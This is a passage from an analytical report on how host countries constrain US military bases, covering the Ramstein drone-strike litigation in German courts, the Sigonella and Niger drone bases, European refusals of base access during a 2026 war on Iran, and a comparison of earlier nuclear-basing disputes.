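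On 19 March 2019 the higher administrative court in Münster partly reversed this decision in a 139-page judgment that examined American practice in detail. The laws of war let an army attack enemy fighters but not civilians. The court found that American officials treated al-Qaeda and its associates everywhere as one enemy in a single, potentially worldwide war, so it was unclear whether the people they targeted were actually fighting in Yemen. Reports of strikes on members of al-Qaeda's religious and propaganda wings strengthened the judges' doubts, and the judges expected more unlawful strikes.

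The court ordered the government to verify that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only as international law allows, and to press Washington to comply if necessary. Extracts in the ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* show that the court refused to order a ban because some drone strikes in Yemen's war could be lawful. Under this ruling, the family's only victory, the relay could have kept running while Germany made inquiries and applied pressure.

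The government appealed to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig, which overturned the Münster judgment on 25 November 2020. The court agreed that Germany could in principle owe protection to foreigners abroad, but it required much stronger proof. Courts would have to establish enough actual violations to form a pattern, rather than rely on serious doubts about the strikes. The court also held that the government had done enough in any case by consulting Washington and obtaining an assurance that American activities at Ramstein would comply with the law.

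The court in Leipzig admitted that the American authorities were very unlikely to supply the information needed to judge the strikes. Talmon concluded that the court had made such lawsuits practically impossible to win, since a plaintiff had to prove a pattern using evidence that only the United States held.

### The Constitutional Court's two conditions

Two of the three relatives, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, complained to the Constitutional Court in March 2021. In its judgment of 15 July 2025 (case 2 BvR 508/21), the court held that the German state has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the laws of war, including in cases that reach beyond Germany. Nobody can sue on that mandate alone. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, a commentary by two law professors, explain that it becomes a duty that a person can invoke in court only under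 two conditions:

- **A sufficient connection to German state authority.** German authorities must have made a specific contribution of some weight to the danger.
- **A serious risk of systematic violation of international law.** The rules at stake must be ones that protect life, and the risk must concern more than isolated cases.

The first condition is fairly generous to plaintiffs. The victims need not be German or live in Germany, and tolerating another state's conduct can be enough of a contribution. The judges consider all the circumstances together instead of working through a fixed list.

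The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reported that the case did not meet the requirements, but the family failed only the second one. Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a commentary for law students, quotes paragraph 118 of the judgment, which treats the German connection as apparently sufficient. The United States had built the station specifically to operate armed drones, German officials knew this, and Germany could influence what happened on its own territory. The same reasoning could apply to other purpose-built links in a weapon's data chain, perhaps including a data centre.

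German officials' knowledge of the plan counted towards the connection. A host that avoided asking questions, as Denmark and Japan did about visiting warships, might therefore owe less under this test than one that insisted on being told. The court did not say this, and a government that deliberately avoided finding out might not owe any less. But the judgment gives cautious officials some reason not to ask.

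The second condition is stricter, although the court relaxed the Leipzig court's version of it. Systematic violations need not have happened already, but there must be strong signs that make them a serious fear rather than a mere possibility. Past violations can be such a sign but are not decisive. Judges can also consider rulings by international courts and reports by human rights organisations.

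The family could not meet this condition, mainly because of a dispute about who counts as a fighter. The United States holds that it may attack members of an armed group at any time, even when they are not fighting, and it identifies members by their formal place in the group or by what they do for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view, under which a person must generally take a direct part in hostilities to become a target. The Constitutional Court found that the American position and American practice were both within the range of defensible legal opinion, and it did not decide which view was correct.

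The number of civilian deaths did not change the result. *Ramstein landmark ruling*, Ermert's article for the German technology news site heise, cites a New America Foundation estimate that the drone war in Yemen killed up to 1,800 people, including up to 150 civilians. The court held that even a high number of civilian deaths could not by itself show a serious risk of systematic violations. An attack that kills civilians is unlawful if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. A court cannot judge that from casualty figures alone, because it also needs to know what the attackers were trying to achieve and what they knew at the time.

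### The government's discretion and its critics

German judges had only a small part in assessing the strikes. The court gave great weight to the legal opinion of the German authorities responsible for foreign and security policy, provided that opinion was defensible. The German government considered the American reading of the law defensible, and the court asked whether that view was defensible. A government can therefore win even if it misreads international law, as long as a reasonable lawyer could make the same mistake.

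The court justified this partly by Germany's need to remain a reliable ally, which it treated as a constitutionally protected interest. It also referred to a basic trust between allies in the legality of each other's actions. Frau and Brunner are not surprised that the United States receives this trust, because German officials know from joint NATO exercises how American forces make decisions. They leave open whether the current American administration will affect it.

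Critics replied that the court had created a duty and then left the government to judge whether it applied. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) argues that the judges missed the chance to give the new mandate "teeth" by fully reviewing the government's view of international law. The bin Ali Jaber family called the ruling "dangerous and disturbing" because it suggested that countries helping the American programme were not responsible for civilian deaths. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at ECCHR, which supported the family, said the judgment nonetheless "leaves the door open for future cases", since courts could at least review such violations.

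Throughout the case, the German government said that it had consulted Washington and had no reason to doubt the American assurance that activities at bases in Germany complied with the applicable law. The Constitutional Court left open whether these steps would have been enough if a duty had existed. The assurance was weak evidence on the main dispute, because both governments could promise to obey the law while disagreeing about whom it allowed them to kill.

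The court decided what the constitution obliged Germany to do, and its reasoning does not prevent a chancellor from asking for stricter targeting rules or the removal of the station. No German government has done so. The family went to court to force an unwilling government to use a power it already had. In the nuclear disputes, by contrast, ministers usually raised the objections themselves, even if parliaments and protesters pushed them to.

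### The test in arms export cases

The first cases to apply the Ramstein test concerned German arms for Israel. In October 2024 the export authority licensed parts, mainly housings, for Israeli tank gearboxes. A Palestinian in Gaza challenged the licences, arguing that the tanks endangered his life. An Israeli air strike had killed his wife and daughter in February 2024, and another killed his father and three brothers that December.

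Hesse's higher administrative court rejected his appeal in September 2025. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance* (2026), by the lawyers Vera Strobel and Sabrina Ohm, the judges applied the Ramstein criteria but called the gearbox licences "normatively neutral", because Germany had no influence over how Israel later used the equipment. A plaintiff has a stronger argument against the relay than against an exported gearbox, because the relay stays on German soil and works only as long as Germany tolerates it.

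In November 2025 the administrative court in Berlin dismissed two other cases against arms exports to Israel on procedural grounds, partly because of the truce in Gaza, according to Hallam (2025), *German court rejects bid to halt arms exports to Israel*.

The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026) then declined to hear the gearbox case in an order of 3 February 2026, because the complainant had not adequately shown that the lower courts had violated his rights. The order reports that numerous United Nations bodies and officials had found serious Israeli violations of the laws of war, but the court did not decide whether they met the second Ramstein condition. It held that Germany's export rules, recent changes in licensing policy and Israeli assurances satisfied the general mandate. ECCHR's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms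 exports to Israel* (2026) describes the result as a state duty that usually gives individuals no right to a specific measure.

That limit matters for bases too, because even a plaintiff who met both Ramstein conditions could generally expect a court to leave the choice of remedy to the government, which might choose more consultations over closing a relay. In *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko, drawing on ECCHR's work for the complainant, objected that the court "treats the existence of laws as evidence of effective protection". Strobel and Ohm noted that the complainant could not obtain confidential information from the Israeli military, the same problem of proof that the Leipzig court had acknowledged. Frau and Brunner were surprised that the judges again invoked Germany's reliability as an ally, because Germany has no alliance with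 Israel.

The courts have confirmed the test but have not yet used it to stop anything. The war on Iran raised the question of Ramstein again in March 2026, when the German parliament's research service examined the possible consequences for Germany if the United States used its German bases for attacks that the service considered unlawful (dpa, *German parliament experts see Iran war as breach of international law*, 2026). The German government imposed no restrictions.

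### Armed drones in Sicily and Niger

Italy asked for more control over American drones than Germany did. In February 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that Italy had agreed to let the United States fly armed drones from Sigonella, where it already based unarmed ones. The permission covered defensive missions to protect American special forces in Libya and elsewhere in North Africa, and Italy would decide on each mission separately. American officials had also wanted to fly offensive strikes from the base, but Italy had not agreed.

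Under these terms, Italy had to decide on each armed take-off, whereas Germany had approved its relay once, in 2011. Italy would also bear less responsibility if a strike went wrong, because it had not approved attacks in general. The restriction made Sigonella less useful for an air campaign but did not prevent one. When the United States bombed the Islamic State group in the Libyan city of Sirte later in 2016, it could also use jets and helicopters from a ship offshore. Italy and the United States have not published the terms or a record of the requests, so outsiders cannot tell how often Italy refused. Italy used its say over Sigonella again in March 2026, during the war on Iran.

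Niger's military government went much further in March 2024, when it declared its agreement on American forces void. The United States had spent about 110 million dollars on a drone base near Agadez, on the edge of the Sahara, from which it watched armed groups across the region. The decision followed a tense visit by American officials who complained about Niger's ties with Russia and Iran. The government's spokesman called the American presence illegal and accused the visitors of condescension. The dispute was about sovereignty and Niger's choice of partners, and the government did not single out the drones as an unacceptable weapon.

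About 1,000 American military personnel had to leave. They handed over their base in the capital, Niamey, in July and the one near Agadez in August. The United States lost its best site for watching the central Sahara. Drones from more distant bases would have to spend more of their flying time getting there and back. American officials looked for new sites in coastal West Africa, but these were farther from much of the area the Agadez drones had covered.

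Niger was the only one of the three hosts to end an American drone operation on its territory, and it did so by giving up its whole military relationship with the United States. Italy kept the relationship but restricted what the drones could do from its soil. After 11 years of litigation in Germany, the relay was still running on the terms that the defence ministry had accepted in 2011.

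## Refusing bases for the war on Iran, 2026

Britain, Spain and Italy had hosted American military aircraft for decades when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They refused American requests during the war because they objected to that one operation, not to a class of weapon, and the aircraft they turned away could return for other purposes. The disputes are recent evidence of how far a host can still control the use of a base and how much its refusal hinders the deploying state.

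According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), Israel and the United States said they wanted regime change and were targeting Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel, at American bases in the region, and at military and civilian sites in Arab states. The two sides reached a conditional ceasefire on 8 April, but American strikes resumed in July.

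### Britain: a refusal, then a limited permission

Before the war, the United States asked to use RAF Fairford, an air base in Gloucestershire, and Diego Garcia, a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean. Prime Minister Keir Starmer reportedly refused in February, according to *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones.

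Just Security's legal analysis *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* explains that a longstanding agreement obliges the United States to seek permission before using British bases for its operations. This is the stronger reading of the "joint decision" that Churchill and Truman promised in 1952, and in February both governments acted as if it were correct. The United States asked for permission, Britain refused, and according to Starmer, Britain had no part in the first strikes.

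Britain reportedly refused because of legal advice from the attorney general. In Just Security's reconstruction, the likely concerns were that Britain might become complicit in an unlawful act by knowingly helping another state commit it, and that it might itself commit aggression by lending its territory for an aggressive war. Chatham House is less sure about the second concern, because lending a base might not amount to aggression without deeper involvement, but it agrees that Britain would have risked sharing responsibility for the attack.

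Both concerns depend on the attack being unlawful. The United States told Congress that it was defending its forces, its homeland and its allies, including Israel. Just Security rejects this argument because Iran had not attacked first and no Iranian attack was imminent. Starmer's government avoided saying publicly whether the attack was lawful.

On 1 March Keir Starmer (2026), in *PM statement on Iran*, announced that the United States could now use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The argument behind the change had four steps:

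1. Iran was attacking countries that had not attacked it, and Gulf governments had asked Britain for help.
2. International law allows a state to use force, or to support another state's use of force, in defence of a country that is under armed attack and asks for help. Lawyers call this collective self-defence.
3. Shooting down missiles in flight would not end the attacks. Starmer said the only way to do that was to destroy the missiles in their depots or the launchers that fired them.
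4. The United States was able to do this and had asked to use British bases for it.

Britain could therefore help stop Iranian missiles without joining the original attack or approving of it. In *Diego Garcia, Hormuz, and all that*, the law professor Alexander Orakhelashvili (2026) notes that Britain told the United Nations on 9 March that at least three Gulf states had requested its help. According to Chatham House, British jets would intercept missiles but not bomb Iran, and the government did not explain whether American bombers flying from British bases would be acting for Britain or only for the United States.

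The first American bomber landed at Fairford on 6 March, according to the defence secretary, John Healey, in *Middle East Update Oral Statement*. Drone Wars UK counted 18 B-1 and B-52 bombers there by 13 March and dates their first bombing missions to 10 March.

On 20 March the British government extended the permission to cover missile sites and other capabilities that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Drone Wars UK objected that ministers had published no legal case for this, and that protecting commercial shipping stretched the meaning of "defensive". Britain had loosened its terms after less than three weeks, and other hosts that had granted restricted access also soon changed theirs.

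### Defensive and offensive missions

Lawyers doubted that anyone could maintain the British distinction between defensive and offensive operations in a war. Just Security considers it sound in principle but hard to apply, partly because the American armed forces do not run the two as separate campaigns. They use the same bases, commanders, supplies and intelligence for both.

Many strikes also serve both defensive and offensive purposes. A strike on a launcher that is about to fire at Dubai is clearly defensive. A missile factory, a depot or a command post might support attacks on the Gulf states, but destroying it would also advance the wider American aim of crippling Iran's armed forces. In a letter to the attorney general, Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted Starmer as including "the infrastructure that sits behind" the launchers, a phrase that could cover all of these.

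The published terms also depended on whom Iran had targeted, covering facilities that had fired at countries "not previously involved in the conflict". Chatham House points out that this excluded launchers aimed at Israel or American troops, and that American pilots might find it hard to accept that they could protect the Gulf states but not their own forces. Iran had presumably used some facilities against all of these targets. It also could not tell which of the bombers overhead were on defensive missions.

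Britain would also lose its legal ground for letting the bombers fly if Iran stopped firing at the Gulf states, so Just Security argued that ministers had to keep reassessing the permission. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer told parliament that use of the bases was "strictly limited to agreed defensive purposes" and that he would keep the decision under review.

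Orakhelashvili rejected more of the government's case. In the University of Birmingham's *UK Government’s legal position on UK’s involvement in the Iran crisis*, he accepted that collective self-defence could justify shooting down drones and missiles, but thought strikes on facilities inside Iran were "plainly beyond" it. The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg reports in his newsletter piece *UK will defend its allies* that Wolfson, the Conservative shadow attorney general, called the government's position "still weak and still wrong".

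Even with a clear rule, someone would have had to check each mission. According to Drone Wars UK, the chain of command was entirely American, and an operations centre abroad assigned the targets, possibly after the bombers had taken off. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, bombers from Fairford joined a pool of aircraft over the country and waited for controllers to call them in. A British officer in an allied operations centre can hold a "red card" to stop a strike by British aircraft, but probably could not stop an American one. Drone Wars UK also worried that American targeting software based on artificial intelligence would make the choice of targets harder to check.

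These are a campaign group's inferences, but the Ministry of Defence declined to tell journalists whether it approved the bombers' targets in advance or checked afterwards what they had hit. Britain could withdraw its permission altogether, because the bombers needed its runway, but it has not shown that it could stop a single mission that broke the terms.

### Britain in July and October

When American strikes resumed in July, Britain was changing prime ministers. Trump wanted to use British bases again, and Andy Burnham, who was about to succeed Starmer, said he planned to be "upfront" with him, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026). On 17 July Starmer and other ministers decided to keep the existing policy. Burnham took office three days later and agreed, according to unnamed officials cited in Al Arabiya's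 *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran* noted that his office made no official statement about the decision.

The limits had some practical importance by then, because Trump was threatening to attack Iranian bridges and power plants. Al Arabiya reports that British officials worried about the legal implications. The permission did not cover such targets, so Burnham could cite the agreed terms if Washington asked to bomb them from Fairford.

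Letting the bombers fly also made Britain a target. Late in July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared that "any base used to launch attacks on Iranian territory" was a legitimate target. At the end of September, British police arrested five men near Fairford on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts, and they later arrested a sixth. An American official told Nick Turse that the plan was to attack the base with several drones (*The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War*, 2026). Burnham said there were "strong indications" of an Iranian role.

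Iran denied any involvement. Police released all six men on bail. *US removes bombers from UK base at centre of suspected Iranian plot* (Herbst-Bayliss and Young, 2026) described the incident as largely unexplained.

The United States withdrew its bombers from Fairford because of a suspected plot, although British permission was still in force. *B-1B Bombers Make Hasty Departure From England* (Altman, 2026) reported that six B-52s had gone home in late September. About a dozen B-1s followed on 4 October. Nothing suggests that Britain had asked them to leave or changed its terms. Snyder's idea of entrapment fits Britain's position closely, since the British government had tried to stay out of the offensive and now faced a threat on its own soil.

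### Spain: no bases and no airspace

Spain refused to let the United States use Rota, a naval base near Cádiz, or Morón, an air base near Seville, for the war. About 15 American aircraft then left the two bases. According to Tom Kington (2026), in *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*, Spain also closed its airspace on 30 March to American aircraft involved in the war, and its defence minister, Margarita Robles, called the war "profoundly illegal and profoundly unjust".

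Spain's terms were easier to enforce than Britain's because they excluded every flight connected with the war. The Spanish government still had to know where an aircraft was going, but it did not have to find out what the crew would do there or judge whether a bomber's target was defensive.

Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain and said the United States could use the bases anyway if it wanted to. President Ford had used bases in Thailand despite Thai objections in 1975, for the *Mayaguez* rescue, and the United States lost its bases there. Despite Trump's remark, the US military treated Spain's refusal as binding and moved its aircraft out.

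The trade threat is harder to assess. The Irish Times' *Trump tells Nato summit that he has ordered all trade with Spain* (2026) reported that Trump told the summit in Ankara on 8 July that he had ordered an end to all trade with Spain. His announcement does not establish that officials carried out the order. The refusal of the bases was also only one of his grievances, because Spain had not agreed to NATO's target for military spending either. A week earlier, Washington had proposed a milder penalty, according to Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026). It would give preference in defence contracts and political access to the allies that raised their military spending most.

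In late August, seven weeks after Trump's announcement, Altman and Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* that the United States was making more room for heavy bombers at the base that Spain had closed to missions against Iran. MiGFlug's *The B-52s Are Coming Back to Spain* (2026), a post on an aviation company's blog, puts the cost at $75.5 million. The enlarged parking area would hold nine unarmed B-52s or three armed ones, presumably because loaded bombers have to stand further apart.

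The US Air Force still had reason to want a bigger parking area at Morón after Spain refused the use of the base for a particular mission. American forces kept their peacetime access, and a later Spanish government might allow the base to be used in another war. Europe also has very few airfields that suit heavy bombers, so a second one besides Fairford would be useful. The expansion gives Washington no new right to fly combat missions from Morón, and if anything, Spain would be withholding a more useful base if it refused again.

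### Italy: the aircraft turned away from Sigonella

Italy's refusal was narrower. In late March, it denied American military aircraft flying from the United States to the Middle East permission to land at Sigonella, a base in Sicily. Italy had earlier agreed to allow some armed drone flights from the base, case by case. An Italian government source confirmed the refusal to Kington on 31 March.

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had explained the rule to parliament earlier that month. Under agreements dating from 1954, the government can give "technical authorizations" for logistics and for operations that do not involve bombing. Any other use of the bases "depends on parliament". The Americans reportedly sent their request after the aircraft had taken off, which the source said left no time to get parliament's approval.

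Italy could therefore refuse without condemning the flights or announcing a general ban. The rule also protected Meloni at home, since most Italian voters opposed the war and she did not have to ask parliament to vote on it. Her office said there was no friction with Washington and that it examined every request case by case. But Italy probably had reasons beyond procedure. Meloni, usually a close ally of Trump, had called the attack on Iran "outside the perimeter of international law", and her government could have looked for a quicker way to approve the aircraft if it had wanted them to land.

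The Americans asked too late for parliament to vote, so the episode shows that Italy enforced its procedure, but not whether parliament would have approved an earlier request.

### The Gulf hosts

Gulf Arab states host the American bases closest to Iran. Chatham House reports that their governments firmly denied allowing any attacks on Iran from their territory, and that several had tried without success to talk Washington out of the war.

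Some of the evidence casts doubt on the Gulf governments' denials. Just Security notes that the centre that normally coordinates American air operations across the region is at Al Udeid in Qatar. A unit that flew attack drones in the campaign was at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. On 2 March friendly fire brought down three American fighters over Kuwait while they were supporting the operation, which implies that Kuwait had at least opened its airspace. None of this proves that a Gulf government approved a strike, since a government could have allowed command, transit or air defence while refusing attack missions.

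Iran could lawfully strike American forces in these host countries in self-defence only if the host had let the United States attack Iran from its soil. Refusing gave a host little protection, however, because Iran either did not believe the refusal or did not care. Iran hit airports, hotels and a port as well as bases. The United Arab Emirates counted 165 ballistic missiles and 541 drones in the opening days. By October Iran had attacked more than 15 bases in the region, according to Turse, and an American official told him that the network of bases there "may never recover".

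In July, after the fighting resumed, the Gulf states pressed Washington to make sure Israel did not rejoin the attacks, because they feared Iranian retaliation against their oil and gas installations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarised.

### What the refusals changed

No public evidence shows that the United States cancelled a mission because a European host refused to help. It attacked Iran on 28 February without British permission, using cruise missiles, drones and aircraft from what its commanders called the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation. The refusals affected where aircraft could land and which routes they could fly.

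| What the host refused | How the United States could manage without it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fairford and Diego Garcia for the first strikes | It used forces already in the region, and other bombers could fly from further away | No bombers at Fairford until 6 March |
| Rota and Morón | It moved about 15 aircraft out and flew bombers from Fairford | Dependence on one main bomber base in Europe |
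| Spanish airspace | Aircraft could fly round Spain | More time and fuel |
| A stopover at Sigonella | Aircraft could stop elsewhere or refuel in the air | A change of plan in mid-flight |

The United States could manage without Spanish bases largely because Britain had relented. Fairford, in England, is about 4,500 kilometres from Tehran in a straight line, while the B-1's home bases in Texas and South Dakota are more than 10,000 kilometres away. A bomber flying from Fairford can make the trip more often and needs fewer tankers. If Britain had kept to its February refusal, the United States could still have bombed Iran, but each aircraft would have flown fewer missions.

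The October withdrawal left the Americans with a longer journey. The Pentagon said that its bombers could still strike "anywhere, anytime", which is probably true of a single raid but less convincing for a long campaign. Diego Garcia also offered a shorter trip, and Turse describes it as increasingly central to the American war effort. But Britain also controls that island, so it could not have replaced Fairford if Britain had refused the use of both.

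Alternative bases closer to Iran had drawbacks too. In July the United States and Israel discussed stationing more American tankers at Ben-Gurion, Israel's main international airport, to bring the total to 40. Making room for them would have required cancelling 30 civilian flights a day, according to an Israeli television report cited by The Jerusalem Post. The report is evidence that parking for tankers was scarce, but not that Spain or Italy caused the shortage, because it did not connect the plan with the European refusals.

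The United States could also work around British limits on the purpose of strikes. If bombers from Fairford attacked the missile sites that Britain had approved, the United States could send other aircraft against targets that Britain had not approved. Drone Wars UK made this point, arguing that Britain was freeing other bases and equipment for the offensive. The limits may have prevented the use of British bases in some attacks, but they did not reduce the number of attacks that the United States could make.

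### What allies owed the United States

American officials complained that such refusals endangered the alliance. Arab News' *UK approves US use of British bases to strike Iran missile sites* reports that in March Trump named Britain among the countries that had "greatly disappointed" him and said it had once been "the Rolls-Royce of allies". Starmer had opened the bases to him on limited terms two weeks earlier. The complaint has some merit, because the United States keeps forces in Europe partly to use them elsewhere, and a base it can't use once a war begins is worth less to it.

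The hosts replied that they had never promised their bases for this war. Italy cited agreements under which parliament decides on any use beyond logistics and non-combat flights. Spain maintained that its basing agreement did not cover the operation. ABC Color's *Robles responde a EE.UU. que España nunca apoyará guerra sin aval* (2026) reported that Robles answered American criticism in June by calling Spain a "responsible and committed" ally that would never support military action without backing in international law. The North Atlantic Treaty commits members to help an ally attacked in Europe or North America, but the United States had started this war in the Middle East.

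Host countries faced risks whether they refused or allowed the use of their bases. The United States threatened Spain over its refusal. Britain gave permission, but was threatened by Iran and still criticised by Trump. Italy faced the mildest visible consequences. It turned away one group of aircraft on procedural grounds and afterwards described its relations with the United States as "solid".

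## When objections changed a deployment and when they did not

The refusals of 2026 forced American aircraft to move but did not stop the war on Iran. In earlier disputes, the results of allied objections ranged from a missile never being deployed to no change. The table compares eight disputes.

| Dispute | What the objection was to | Lever | Could the host see the weapon? | Substitutes | Cost to the host | Result |
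|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads for NATO countries, 1957–63 | Peacetime storage (Norway, Denmark), storage without control (France), use without consent (Italy) | Territory and, for Italy, its signature on a stockpile agreement | Yes, but not always how many | Yes, in other NATO countries | Criticism from NATO officials | Stopped in peacetime (Norway, Denmark), moved (France), made conditional (Italy) |
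| Plans for nuclear use in West Germany, 1955–86 | When and where NATO would fire | German crews and a seat in NATO's planning group | The weapons yes, the war plans only partly | None for the territory, some for the crews | Little | Consultation added, final decision unchanged |
| Neutron warhead, 1977–78 | One type of warhead, and being its only host | A promise that Carter wanted before production | Yes, once the press revealed it | None outside Europe | Schmidt lost support at home | Delayed, then never deployed |
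| Longer-range missiles, 1979–87 | Number and timing (Netherlands) | Consent to 48 of 572 missiles | Yes | Yes, four other hosts | Criticism from allies | Delayed in the Netherlands until a treaty stopped it, mostly unchanged elsewhere |
| Replacement for Lance, 1987–90 | A new short-range missile (West Germany) | The main deployment area | Yes | Hardly any | A quarrel with Washington and London | Delayed, then stopped |
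| Nuclear weapons on ships and aircraft, 1957–2016 | Their entry into Greenland, Japan and New Zealand | Ports, airspace and bases | No | Yes for New Zealand, few for the others | New Zealand lost its American guarantee | Visits stopped (New Zealand), made conditional in 1968 (Greenland), unchanged (Japan) |
| Drone relay at Ramstein, since 2011 | Strikes in Yemen (a Yemeni family, not the German government) | The site, which only the government could withdraw | The station yes, the use of its data no | Probably, after rerouting | None, as the government did not object | Unchanged |
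| War on Iran, 2026 | One operation | Runways and airspace | The aircraft yes, their targets no | Yes | American threats against Spain, Iranian threats against Britain | Moved (Spain, Italy), made conditional (Britain) |

### Substitutes and timing

The outcome depended most on whether the United States could put the weapon somewhere else. It had wanted the neutron warhead and the replacement for Lance mainly for West Germany, and neither reached Europe. When another country would take the weapons or aircraft, an objection usually changed only where they went, as France's did in the 1950s and Spain's did in 2026.

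Objections also worked better before a weapon arrived. A government can hold off a new missile by postponing its decision, but it has to openly demand that an ally remove one already deployed. No host's objection in the eight disputes clearly removed nuclear weapons already on its soil. Italy and West Germany, which had such weapons, obtained promises about their use instead.

West Germany is the main exception to the rule about substitutes. NATO could not defend the country from anywhere else, yet Bonn never gained a veto over nuclear use. It relied on the weapons for its own safety, so it could hardly threaten to send them away. The Netherlands is the opposite kind of exception. It had little leverage, but it avoided hosting missiles because the INF Treaty was concluded before they were due to arrive.

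A ban was weaker when the host country could not check for the weapon, but it could still work. The United States brought nuclear weapons into Japan and Greenland despite public bans. New Zealand could not inspect visiting warships either, but it could enforce its ban because it was willing to lose their visits.

Hosts that faced worse consequences for objecting did not have more effect on deployments. New Zealand faced the worst consequences but hardly hampered American operations, while West Germany held up a whole missile programme and faced only a quarrel.

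Eight disputes are too few to prove a rule, and the United States was the deploying state in all of them. Larger bodies of evidence help to test the rule.

### What studies of bases and alliances have found

In the largest count, Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found 1,126 formal American requests to use foreign territory or airspace for particular operations between 1945 and 2013. Hosts granted 1,014, restricted 57 and refused 55. They refused 11 of the 33 requests for limited strikes, but only 10 of the 124 for major combat operations.

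Refusals made some missions harder or riskier, but Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found none that prevented a mission from succeeding. In April 1986, France and Spain would not let American bombers based in Britain cross their airspace to attack Libya. The bombers instead took a longer route round the Iberian Peninsula, on a mission that lasted 13 hours and required up to 12 refuellings per aircraft.

Turkey's refusal in 2003 had a similar result. The United States wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, and it offered Turkey $6 billion in special aid in return for full cooperation, according to Yeo in *The Politics of Overseas Military Bases*. The Turkish parliament refused to admit the troops, and the United States invaded mainly from Kuwait.

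These cases support the rule about substitutes, but only for operations. An air force can find another route in a day, whereas a missile with a range of 450 kilometres has to be based within that distance of its target. The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how often allies can stop a weapon from being deployed.

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh also counted challenges to the standing American presence between 1950 and 2014. They found 57 new restrictions but only 17 evictions. On 38 occasions the United States had to pay more to stay. On 18 occasions it paid more for narrower rights. Over time, the most common restrictions became cuts in the size of the presence and limits on the types of forces or activities allowed.

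The political scientist Alexander Cooley, in *Base Politics* (2008), attributes such challenges mainly to the host's domestic politics. Established democracies tend to honour basing agreements, while countries moving from dictatorship to democracy are the most likely to contest them, because new leaders can attack a deal the old regime made. Kent Calder, in *Embattled Garrisons* (2007), also treats a change of regime as a major danger to foreign bases. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's figures fit this pattern, with 34 of 49 challenges between 1970 and 1990 coming from authoritarian or democratising states that hosted bases mainly for payment.

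The eight disputes cannot test this explanation because nearly all the hosts were established democracies. It better fits Niger, where a new military government expelled the Americans. Together, the two bodies of evidence suggest that regime change threatens the whole base, while an established democracy is more likely to object to a particular weapon or war while keeping the alliance.

Payment can buy a host's tolerance, but it also encourages other hosts to ask for more. Frank Nash, who reviewed American bases for President Eisenhower, warned in 1957 that the price paid in one country "becomes known to other nations similarly situated". The State Department feared that political concessions would have the same effect when it tried to keep Italy from obtaining a written right of consent.

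Some benefits go to the people around the base rather than to the government. *Beyond the Wire* (2022), by Michael Allen, Michael Flynn, Carla Martinez Machain and Andrew Stravers, draws on surveys in 14 host countries. People who had met American personnel, or whose income depended partly on them, were more likely to view the American presence favourably. Such support may help a government keep a base open, but the finding is weaker evidence of how people would respond to a new weapon, because those who welcome the jobs may still fear becoming a target.

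Allies could also influence Washington without threatening to withhold anything. Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Cooperation among Democracies*, argues that the Western European and Canadian allies influenced American foreign policy in the Cold War more than most analysts assume. He identifies three ways in which they did so, and the disputes over nuclear weapons offer examples of each:

- **Norms of timely consultation.** NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany a part in drafting the guidelines on first use.
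- **Domestic pressure as a bargaining tool.** The Dutch prime minister, Dries van Agt, could resist demands to accept cruise missiles because his government might have fallen if he had given in.
- **Coalitions across borders.** In 1961 the American ambassador in Rome and NATO's supreme commander both pressed Washington to meet Italy's wishes.

Risse-Kappen bases his argument on case studies of the Korean War, the nuclear test ban talks and the Cuban missile crisis. The missile crisis fits poorly with a theory of consultation, because Kennedy promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey without asking the Turks. A president can consider allies' interests without consulting them, but an ally that isn't consulted can't correct him if he misjudges what it wants.

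His theory, unlike the rule about substitutes, explains why the United States conceded a right of consent to Italy. The United States had stored weapons there for years without conceding this right and could have continued, and no Italian government had threatened to expel the weapons. It agreed partly because American officials thought the Italian request was legitimate. This kind of influence produced promises and guidelines more often than it stopped a weapon.

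### Aegis Ashore: cancelled on land, moved to sea

In December 2017 the Japanese government decided to buy two batteries of Aegis Ashore, an American land-based system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It chose army training grounds in Akita and Yamaguchi prefectures as the sites. Residents feared the radar's radio waves, the risk of attack, and the booster that drops from each interceptor soon after launch. The defence ministry lost more trust in 2019, when it admitted errors in the survey it had used to choose the Akita site.

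Officials had promised people in Yamaguchi that the boosters would land inside the training ground. In June 2020 the defence minister, Taro Kono, halted the project because keeping that promise would have required a redesign costing about 200 billion yen and taking ten years or more. The government cancelled both sites later that month. In December it decided to put the equipment on two new warships instead.

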